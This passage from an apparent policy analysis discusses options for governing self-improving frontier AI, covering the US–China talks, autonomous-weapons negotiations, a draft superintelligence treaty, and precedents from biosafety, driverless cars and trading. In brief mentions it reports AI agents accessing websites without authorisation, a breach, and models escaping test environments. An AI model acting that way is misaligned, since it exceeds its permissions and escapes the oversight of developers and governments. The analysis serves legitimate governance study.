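Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The evidence for this agreement is mostly Bessent's word. It appeared in no written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and China's account of the meeting mentions keeping AI under human control but no military limits (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti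 nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is still broader than the understanding Joe Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The incident channel is more relevant to self-improving AI, but it also lacks details. Ten days before the planned meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

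Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about which incidents should trigger the channel's use. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's, and neither test would cover a laboratory that doubled its pace of research.

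Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, so officials might have nothing to pass on unless a company volunteered information or a state shared its reports. The FRONTIER Act would create one. Its sponsors could fairly argue that Washington needs the bill to deal with China, which would help them persuade colleagues who think AI rules only benefit China.

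### "China will not stop"

Opponents of national limits argue that an American pause would stop only American companies. They say Chinese developers would keep going, overtake them, and build the same dangerous systems under a government that Americans trust less. The world would still be in danger, and the United States would have lost its influence over that danger.

This objection is serious for bans and long pauses but weak for monitoring and audits, which take very little of a frontier developer's time. Anthropic, for example, kept training new models during METR's review. The objection has moderate force against an emergency order, which could idle a company's best model for months while leaving its competitors unaffected.

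One reply is that the United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies trying to build their own chips were "probably many years behind". On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Congress may soon write stricter chip controls into law.

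A lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. Export controls also encourage Chinese companies to make their own chips, which would weaken the controls over time. The controls could probably allow time for a pause of some months, but relying on them for an indefinite pause would be rash.

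Khanna replies that neither government wants to lose control of AI. Whether this is enough for a deal depends on how likely each thinks it is to lose control. Suppose a government counts winning the race as a gain of 1, losing control as a loss of L, and a pause by both sides as 0. If its rival has already stopped, racing on is worth (1 − p) − pL, where p is the chance of losing control. Stopping is better if p is greater than 1/(1 + L). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

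A government that put the risk at 20% would stop if it could be sure its rival had stopped too, so good verification might be enough to make a deal hold. At 5%, it would keep racing even with that assurance, so a treaty would need penalties as well. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", which suggests he would put the risk very low. Xi told him in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, according to the Chinese state agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's statement sounds more worried, but it is an easy one to make. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, which is some evidence that it worries at least as much about falling behind.

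The argument from shared interest therefore looks premature for these two leaders, though a bad enough incident could change both estimates. Verification would matter either way, and the autonomous-weapons talks show how difficult it can be.

### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person intervening. The soldier who switches it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose remote operator chooses each target is not an autonomous weapon.

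Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. A formal expert group began meeting in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the group to work out the elements of an "instrument", a word they chose because it could mean a treaty or something weaker.

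Four large military powers have taken different positions:

- The United States argues that the existing laws of war are adequate. Its own military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.
- Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has been the most persistent opponent of new binding rules.
- China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but under a very narrow definition. The weapon would have to act without human intervention throughout, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.
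- India says a binding treaty would be premature and wants any talks to stay inside the convention.

China's last criterion is one of the few attempts by a major power to define a dangerous self-improving machine in order to ban it. But the full definition would ban almost nothing, because it covers only weapons that can't be switched off, and no army wants those. Khanna's proposed ban on self-improving AI has a similar weakness.

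Supporters of a treaty have had more success in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but aren't binding. The Assembly passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in December 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. India voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024, and China abstained both times. In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

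In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The convention's review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was the last realistic chance to start on one. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations, and that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. According to diplomats cited in The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

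The parties agreed that the expert group would spend two more years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". It is some progress, because the parties have at last agreed to write something. But the countries that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block one again in 2028, fourteen years after the talks began.

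Some observers and former military officials want governments to prepare for a process outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Such a process produced a ban on anti-personnel landmines in 14 months. Canada invited governments to negotiate the ban in October 1996, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined. A landmine treaty can save many lives without them, but a treaty on frontier AI could do little without the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are.

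### Which obstacles apply to self-improving AI

The dispute over definitions in the weapons talks would arise in almost the same form in talks on AI research. Governments can't agree on how much human involvement makes a weapon acceptable. A commander might approve a whole operation, a list of targets or each strike, and Bessent's phrase "major military operation" would leave most individual strikes outside the Trump–Xi understanding. In AI research, a person might approve a research programme, a batch of experiments or each change to the code. A treaty that required "human control" without specifying the level of approval would let each country choose the loosest.

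Some limits on AI development might be easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons. Two drones can be identical except for a software setting that decides whether the operator has to confirm an attack, and inspecting a drone would not reveal how soldiers used it in battle. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity to supply a town, which are hard to hide. But a pause on large training runs would be much easier to check than a limit on AI R&D automation, because a data centre full of research agents looks from outside like one that answers customers' questions.

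The military value of autonomous weapons is probably the main reason there is no treaty. A drone that can finish its attack after jamming cuts its radio link is useful in a war like the one in Ukraine, and no government at war wants to give it up. The convention's ban on blinding lasers, agreed in 1995 before any army had used them widely, succeeded partly because the lasers had so little military value. Self-improving AI could be worth far more than either weapon, to armies and to the economy.

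If governments believe the danger from self-improving and highly autonomous AI is real, they have a selfish reason to restrict it that they lack for autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon mostly endangers the other side and nearby civilians, while an AI system that escapes its developer could do the most damage in the country that built it.

Washington and Beijing could avoid the consensus rule by making a deal without the other 126 parties to the weapons convention and then pressing other countries to join. Either government could still block such a deal. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, so the two governments also disagree about where to negotiate.

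### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of more capable general AI until it could proceed safely. People could keep using current systems.

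The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and let inspectors monitor them. Countries would also have to locate their AI chips and move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities.

The two limits work together. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. A hidden cluster of 16 would therefore need about five years to complete a run of 10^24 operations. A country that wanted to cheat would have to link many small clusters, and so divert many chips. A good register of chips would give inspectors a chance of noticing.

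The draft goes further than the American bills on self-improvement because it would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, researchers could keep getting more capability out of 10^24 operations until the limit meant little. The ban is also the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but would struggle to detect an algorithm that fits on a laptop and could be written with help from a permitted model. The proposed checks include interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers, which would work much better in California than in a country where whistleblowers risk prison.

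Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such an agreement and that advances in AI could make it less effective. But some of the preparation doesn't need a treaty. The Chip Security Act would track exported chips. If Congress passes it, extending the tracking to chips inside the United States would give American negotiators something to offer in return when they ask to count China's chips.

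## Precedent: limits on dangerous biological research

The US government has limited dangerous biological research mainly by attaching conditions to grants, and Congress has rarely passed a law that binds every laboratory. The main cases are experiments in the 1970s that joined DNA from different organisms, experiments since 2011 that make viruses more dangerous, and the editing of human embryos. These limits are closer to rules on self-improving AI than most technology laws are, because they govern research before anyone has a product to sell.

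### Recombinant DNA, from moratorium to guidelines

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. American scientists first reported making it in 1972 and 1973. Some of them worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from something such as a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off the riskiest experiments until someone assessed the hazards. The group had no power to enforce this moratorium, but scientists seem to have kept to it.

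In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with some lawyers, officials and journalists present. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that became stricter as the risk rose. For riskier experiments they wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the scientists went home believing they had calmed the public, but newspapers then ran scare headlines.

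Senator Ted Kennedy held hearings two months later. He complained that the scientists had been making public policy in private, according to *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017). His first bill, which would only have created a commission to study the subject, passed the Senate in May 1976 but died in the House.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. A university could lose its grants for breaking the guidelines, but a company that took no NIH money could ignore them.

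The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of a Harvard laboratory. Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend experiments at the second-highest of four containment levels while a review board of eight citizens studied the matter. In February 1977 the city council passed a law that let the work resume under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's. Spivak and colleagues list five other towns that passed their own rules, along with the states of Maryland and New York.

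### Why the federal bills failed

Members of Congress introduced 14 bills on the subject between the release of the guidelines and the end of 1978, none of which became law. Kennedy's new bill would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Other bills included prison sentences.

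One reason is that the evidence changed. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened bacterium used in most experiments was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that some of the scientists who first raised the alarm now considered the research safe and were working hard to remove the strictest parts of Kennedy's bill, so Kennedy had lost his best witnesses. These scientists also wanted to get on with their own experiments, which gave legislators reason to be wary of their advice. But nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA in the half-century since, which suggests the advice was sound.

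The guidelines had also made legislation much less urgent. Most sponsors accepted them as the right safety standard, so a statute would mainly have extended them to companies. Congress therefore argued about how to administer them, including whether federal law should override local rules.

Harvard lobbied for federal rules on DNA research that would override state and local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that the university withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment softened the bill's language on federal standards. Sullivan found that scientists worried Congress would leave states and towns free to impose tighter limits or ban the research. The same dispute has divided the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act.

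Money may have mattered too. In September 1978, the company Genentech announced that scientists had used recombinant DNA to make human insulin. Spivak and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that such benefits outweighed the ethical concerns in Congress.

The guidelines have outlasted all the bills, but in August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover a wider range of biological hazards and cut paperwork for low-risk work (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The new policy would still be a condition of funding (NIH summary, 2026).

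### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research say it helps scientists prepare vaccines for viruses that might evolve anyway. Critics say an accident could start a pandemic.

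Federal policy has changed repeatedly since then, as Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) and later official documents show.

| Policy | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 pause | Experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | Funding paused; 18 letters went to 14 institutions |
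| 2017 framework | Experiments expected to create or use any enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | Health department review before funding |
| May 2024 policy | Enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, plus other risky work on a longer list of agents | Review by institutions and funders, due to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 executive order | Experiments that make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible | NIH ended some foreign projects and suspended other funding |
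| July 2026 policy | Work that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society | Federal funding banned; borderline projects need outside review |

People disagreed about whether the narrower definitions covered particular projects. In one NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers put spike proteins from other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus, and the altered viruses could infect human cells. Some critics said the 2014 pause should have covered this study. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied.

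The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) takes a broader approach, replacing lists of pathogens with outcomes such as resistance to treatment or a wider range of hosts. It also covers work with a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes. A project counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect such an outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", and a single federal review body must then assess it.

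Broad wording can also restrict useful research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to prevent and treat disease. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria for the new definition. Anyone drafting a ban on self-improving AI faces the same choice between narrow and broad wording.

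Anyone drafting a pause has reason to expect delays. The 2014 pause lasted just over three years. The May 2025 order set deadlines of a few months for new restrictions, but Reason (2025) reported in September that they had passed without a policy. The policy arrived more than 14 months after the order.

Even then the suspension continued. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, which it had 120 days to do. That period ended on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, showed no such requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days in one section and 180 in another. Whichever deadline applies, a temporary suspension has now lasted 19 months. The Sanders–Casar pause, which also has no fixed end,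 could easily last longer.

### Why private laboratories escaped

All five policies in the table work through federal funding. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. According to a footnote in the July 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function work in the United States would take a new statute.

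Officials have made the funding conditions broad and strict, though. An institution that receives any federal money for life sciences has to check all its research in the field and report dangerous projects, even those that somebody else paid for. If it breaks the reporting rules, it can lose all federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Recipients also have to accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them for fraud if they lie. But the government only strongly encourages companies that take no federal money to follow similar procedures, warning that they might lose their chance of future grants if they don't.

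The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which Congress strengthened in 2002 after the 2001 anthrax letters. Anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin has to register, regardless of who funds the work. By 2023 the programme covered 226 organisations and 8,599 people. A list is easy to enforce because an inspector can check what is in a freezer, but it is less useful against an experiment that creates something new. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) calls the programme only a partial exception to the lack of a general biosafety law.

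Grant conditions can also affect private companies through their customers. By 13 July 2027, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to Harvard Medical School. A supplier that wants those customers will have to follow the policy, even if it has never received a grant. The government could do something similar with AI by buying models only from developers that report how much of their research is done by AI. That would be worth trying, but it would have little effect on a company whose revenue comes mostly from private customers.

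Congress has considered firmer rules, but they too would cover only federally funded research. A Senate committee approved the Risky Research Review Act in the last Congress, and the bill's sponsors have reintroduced it. It would create a board that could block federal funding for high-risk projects. The bill would also make it harder for a later administration to weaken the review. The Congressional Research Service warns that restricting funding alone could push researchers into private institutions or to countries with looser rules.

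### The spending clause on embryo editing

Heritable embryo editing makes genetic changes that the resulting person could pass on to children. Congress has blocked American trials since the 2016 budget with one clause in the bill that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

A company must apply to the FDA before testing a new treatment on people, and the trial can normally begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. The clause forbids the FDA to spend money on receiving an application that involves an embryo with a heritable change. FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* notes that the latest version also bars such applications from taking effect. Without that provision, a company could argue that its trial was allowed to begin because the FDA had not objected.

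Congress passed the clause with very little legislative work. In 2015, after researchers in China reported editing human embryos, House members added the restriction to the agriculture spending bill, which also funds the FDA. It then went into the large spending act that President Barack Obama signed on 18 December. An international summit on gene editing had ended two weeks earlier, and the National Academies were still studying the ethics. Spivak and colleagues complain that Congress cut the national conversation short. They also point out that the clause interfered with the FDA's review of a different technique, which aims to prevent diseases that mothers pass on through mitochondrial DNA. A separate bill with its own hearings might have distinguished this technique from embryo editing.

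The clause lasts only one budget year, so Congress has to keep renewing it. In 2019 Sanford Bishop, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the bill, left the clause out. Robert Aderholt, a Republican, proposed putting it back. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that the clause denied every application regardless of its merits. She and Bishop accepted the clause anyway. Bishop said he had come to see it as a safeguard until the committees that normally write health policy stepped in.

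Those committees still haven't replaced the clause. The House committee's *FY26 Ag Bill Summary* (2025) lists keeping it among its achievements, and the House put it in its 2027 bill, which reached the Senate in June 2026 (Daily Intake's *House Appropriations Committee Releases Report Explaining Subcommittee's Disposition to Food Law Topics* (2026)). Keeping the clause only requires copying last year's text, while members who want to remove it have to start a debate about designer babies during budget negotiations. Few companies have had enough money at stake to pay for a campaign against it.

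The embryo clause works because drug law already makes companies get permission before a trial, so Congress only had to stop the FDA from giving it. Sponsors of an AI ban could also attach a short clause to a must-pass bill and renew it every year. But withholding an agency's money would not stop a training run or a company's use of AI in its own research, because neither needs federal approval.

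If Congress created a licence for frontier models, a clause in a later spending bill could turn the licence into a ban by forbidding officials to process applications. Opponents could block emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act the same way, by forbidding the Commerce Department to spend money on them. Sponsors of either kind of law would have to keep such clauses out of the spending bills every year.

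### How far AI research resembles these cases

The biggest difference between the two fields is who pays for the research. Funding conditions cover perhaps three-quarters of American research on human pathogens, but companies and their investors pay for nearly all frontier AI development. A rule like the 1976 guidelines would cover university researchers but not the AI laboratories that prompted the concern. The White House accord does cover those laboratories, but they do not face even the loss of a grant if they break it. The accord could also weaken the case for a statute, as the guidelines did, by letting members of Congress say that safeguards are already in place.

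Regulators would also find it harder to learn about AI work in advance. Biologists describe an experiment in a grant application before they do it, and usually publish it afterwards. The bird flu studies became a public controversy because the researchers wanted to publish them. An AI developer doesn't have to submit an application to anyone and can keep its best methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's review. Governments would first have to require AI developers to report their work, whereas in biology the grant system already supplied much of the information.

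Expert opinion is harder to compare. The scientists who warned about recombinant DNA changed their minds within about three years, while virologists and biosafety specialists still disagree about gain-of-function research after fifteen. Warnings from inside the AI industry grew louder during 2026, and models escaped from test environments. That is better evidence of danger than Kennedy had in 1977. But AI companies employ many of the people best able to judge the risk, so Congress will again depend on witnesses with a stake in the answer. If those witnesses came to believe the danger had passed, the bills would probably lose support as quickly as Kennedy's did, and outsiders would have little means of checking whether they were right.

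Money probably makes AI the hardest technology to limit. The strictest limit, on embryo trials, has lasted in a field with almost no sales. Legislation to regulate recombinant DNA failed in Congress just as companies were beginning to see what the technology could earn. Moral disapproval explains some of this difference, since many people object to designer babies even if the technique is safe, and three cases are too few to separate its effect from that of money. But frontier AI developers already have large revenues and a well-funded lobby, which biotechnology companies did not have when Kennedy's bill failed.

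## Precedent: self-driving cars and automated trading

Self-driving cars and automated trading are commercial technologies, so the US government could not control them through research grants the way it did with biology. It relied mostly on agencies that already had legal power over vehicles and markets, and some of them acted within weeks of an accident. Congress has been trying to pass a general law on self-driving cars since 2017, without success.

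### Why the federal car bills stalled

Nevada passed the first state law on self-driving cars in 2011, and Florida and California followed in 2012. Normally the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles and the states license drivers. Driving software is part of the vehicle and also acts as its driver, so both levels of government can claim authority to regulate it.

In September 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote, six weeks after its introduction. The bill would have stopped states from regulating the design or performance of self-driving systems. It would also have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 vehicles a year that didn't meet existing safety standards.

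The Senate version, the AV START Act, cleared the Commerce Committee the next month without opposition. Several Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, then blocked quick passage, objecting that the bill would override state rules before there were federal standards to replace them. Trial lawyers wanted a guarantee that injured people could sue manufacturers instead of going to private arbitration. The bill lapsed after its sponsor, John Thune, offered concessions and failed to attach it to a spending package in December 2018.

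In March 2018, while the Senate was considering the bill, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days later. In the Senate, the death made the bill harder to pass because its main purpose was to put more self-driving cars on the road. An AI disaster could also make the FRONTIER Act harder to pass if voters came to see the act mainly as a way to override state safety laws.

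A new SELF DRIVE Act has also stalled. A House subcommittee approved it 12–11 in February 2026, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), whereas the full committee had approved the 2017 bill 54–0. The new bill had not advanced further by mid-October, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026). It would again override state laws, and Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) describes union resistance to it. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames lawyers who profit from accidents. Trial lawyers did help stop the 2018 bill, but unions and state officials have their own reasons to object.

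Rules for driverless trucks got further as part of a $580 billion highway bill, which a different House committee approved 62–2 in May. The Transportation Department would have two years to write a safety standard, and manufacturers would have to show that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. The sponsors avoided two of the usual disputes by leaving liability to the courts (FreightWaves, *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*) and requiring a person on board when a vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children (Mondaq, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*, 2026). The vote doesn't clearly measure support for the truck rules, because the bill also pays for roads across the country.

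The highway bill never reached the House floor. The current law expires on 11 December, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will extend it and leave the new bill to the next Congress. Sponsors who plan to attach AI rules to a must-pass bill face the same risk, because Congress can often meet a deadline by extending the old law.

Companies have kept expanding their robotaxi fleets while states are still writing rules for them. More than 4,000 robotaxis now operate in the United States. In Colorado, where a Waymo taxi drove through a pedestrian-only farmers market in September, one legislator wants a clear way to ticket driverless cars, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026).

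### What regulators did without a new law

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems. It used its power under existing vehicle safety law to demand information from manufacturers. The agency first gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, and later extended the deadline to five days.

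NHTSA could have issued that order soon after the Tempe death, but it waited more than three years, until a new administration had taken office. An agency with enough legal power can act quickly, but only if its leaders want to.

California acted much faster against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise couldn't legally operate in California without a permit, so it had to stop. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports.

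Frontier AI developers don't need permits, so a state can't stop one by withdrawing its permit. They also have no federal duty to report incidents, whereas NHTSA imposed one on car companies.

### Where companies need approval first

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorise each type of self-driving vehicle before it goes on the road, and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. Ministers introduced the bill in November 2023 and it became law in May 2024, but the law commissions had spent about four years preparing it. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, three years after passage.

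Car companies had a reason to welcome this law, because approval gave them a market. British traffic law assumed a human driver, so without new legislation they had no clear way to run a commercial driverless service. A licence for frontier models would offer developers much less, because they can already build and sell their models.

The effect of government inaction depends on what the law already allows. In November, a Washington, D.C. council committee rejected a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis by 2028, with a cap of 800 across all companies. Unions had campaigned against the bill over safety and jobs, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*. Inaction keeps driverless taxis off the streets there because they are not yet allowed, whereas inaction on frontier AI lets companies carry on.

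### Trading pauses five weeks after the flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves Stock-By-Stock Circuit Breaker Rules* (2010). Regulators' staff later concluded that an automated program selling a large position regardless of price can set off extreme price movements, and that other programs can make them worse.

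Twelve days after this "flash crash", the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, proposed pausing trading in a stock whenever its price moved 10% or more within five minutes (SEC, 2010). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, approved the pauses on 10 June and expected them to begin as early as the next day. In September it extended them to the 1,000 or so largest stocks. At the end of May 2012 it approved a more refined system that prevents trades outside a set price band (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Approves Rules Related to 'Flash Crash'*, 2012).

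The pauses were easy to accept because they were short, treated all traders alike and depended on a number everyone could see. The exchanges had also written the proposal themselves, so the SEC had little opposition to overcome. Frontier developers have no comparable body that can write binding rules for its members. A similar automatic stop for AI could cut off an agent that contacts an unapproved outside system, but it wouldn't help with a gradual rise in AI R&D automation.

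More demanding rules took longer. In January 2010, before the crash, the SEC proposed requiring brokers with direct access to exchanges to check orders before sending them. It adopted the rule that November. In August 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. The 2010 rule hadn't prevented the accident, but it let the SEC penalise Knight for weak controls. In 2013 the SEC proposed Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and operators of other important market systems to test their technology and report serious failures. The SEC adopted the final version 20 months later.

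### Why Regulation AT failed

In December 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed a more ambitious rule called Regulation AT. It would have required many automated trading firms to register, follow detailed risk controls, and keep their source code available to the government. CFTC staff could have obtained the code without a subpoena or a vote by the commissioners.

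The industry objected to nearly every part of the proposal. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the first round of comments brought 54 letters, and all 19 letters in a second round expressed concern. Firms that held no customer money questioned why they should register. They also complained that the detailed controls did not account for differences between businesses.

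The commission revised the proposal in November 2016, reducing three layers of risk controls to two and requiring a commission vote before staff could demand source code. Chairman Timothy Massad pointed out that staff could normally see records that firms had to keep without any such vote. J. Christopher Giancarlo, the Republican commissioner, still voted no. His reasons are in Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*:

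- A subpoena lets the owner challenge a demand for code, and the new procedure did not.
- Hackers had already stolen 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and the proposal included no specific protection for the code.
- Other regulators, including foreign governments, would copy the rule and demand the code behind phones, search engines and driverless cars.

The first objection was partly that the CFTC didn't need the provision. It could already get code with a subpoena, and since both routes required a commission vote, Giancarlo saw no gain in speed. The commission had taken on its hardest fight for a provision that added little to its existing power.

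The revised proposal went out for comment four days before the 2016 election. Giancarlo became acting chairman in January 2017, and the CFTC never finished the rule. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw it. Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that it would have locked in a 2015 list of controls as technology changed. The commissioners instead proposed three general principles for exchanges, which Commissioner Rostin Behnam dismissed as three sentences that did not "really do anything". He was right that the principles mostly described what exchanges already did, though they added a duty to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

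An AI law that gave officials copies of training code or model weights would face the same objections, and theft of those copies could do much more harm. Giancarlo suggested a better approach, which was to examine code only at the owner's premises or on computers with no internet connection. The FRONTIER Act's outside assessors could work this way.

### How quickly each rule moved

| Action | Start | Outcome | Time |
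|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Cruise | Accident, October 2023 | Permits suspended, October 2023 | 22 days |
| Stock trading pauses | Flash crash, May 2010 | Approved, June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Regulation SCI | Proposal, March 2013 | Adopted, November 2014 | 20 months |
| Crash-reporting order | Tempe death, March 2018 | Issued, June 2021 | 39 months |
| Regulation AT | Proposal, December 2015 | Withdrawn, July 2020 | 55 months, no rule |
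| General federal law on self-driving cars | House bill, July 2017 | None by December 2026 | More than 9 years |

Only agencies with existing powers acted within weeks, but Regulation AT, which was never adopted, also came from such an agency. The requirements placed on companies mattered too. Crash reports and short trading pauses left companies in control of their technology, while access to source code threatened to expose their most valuable secrets. Britain adopted a prior approval requirement that opened a market, but the 2017 US House bill did not make manufacturers wait for approval of their safety assessments.

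### Existing powers over frontier AI

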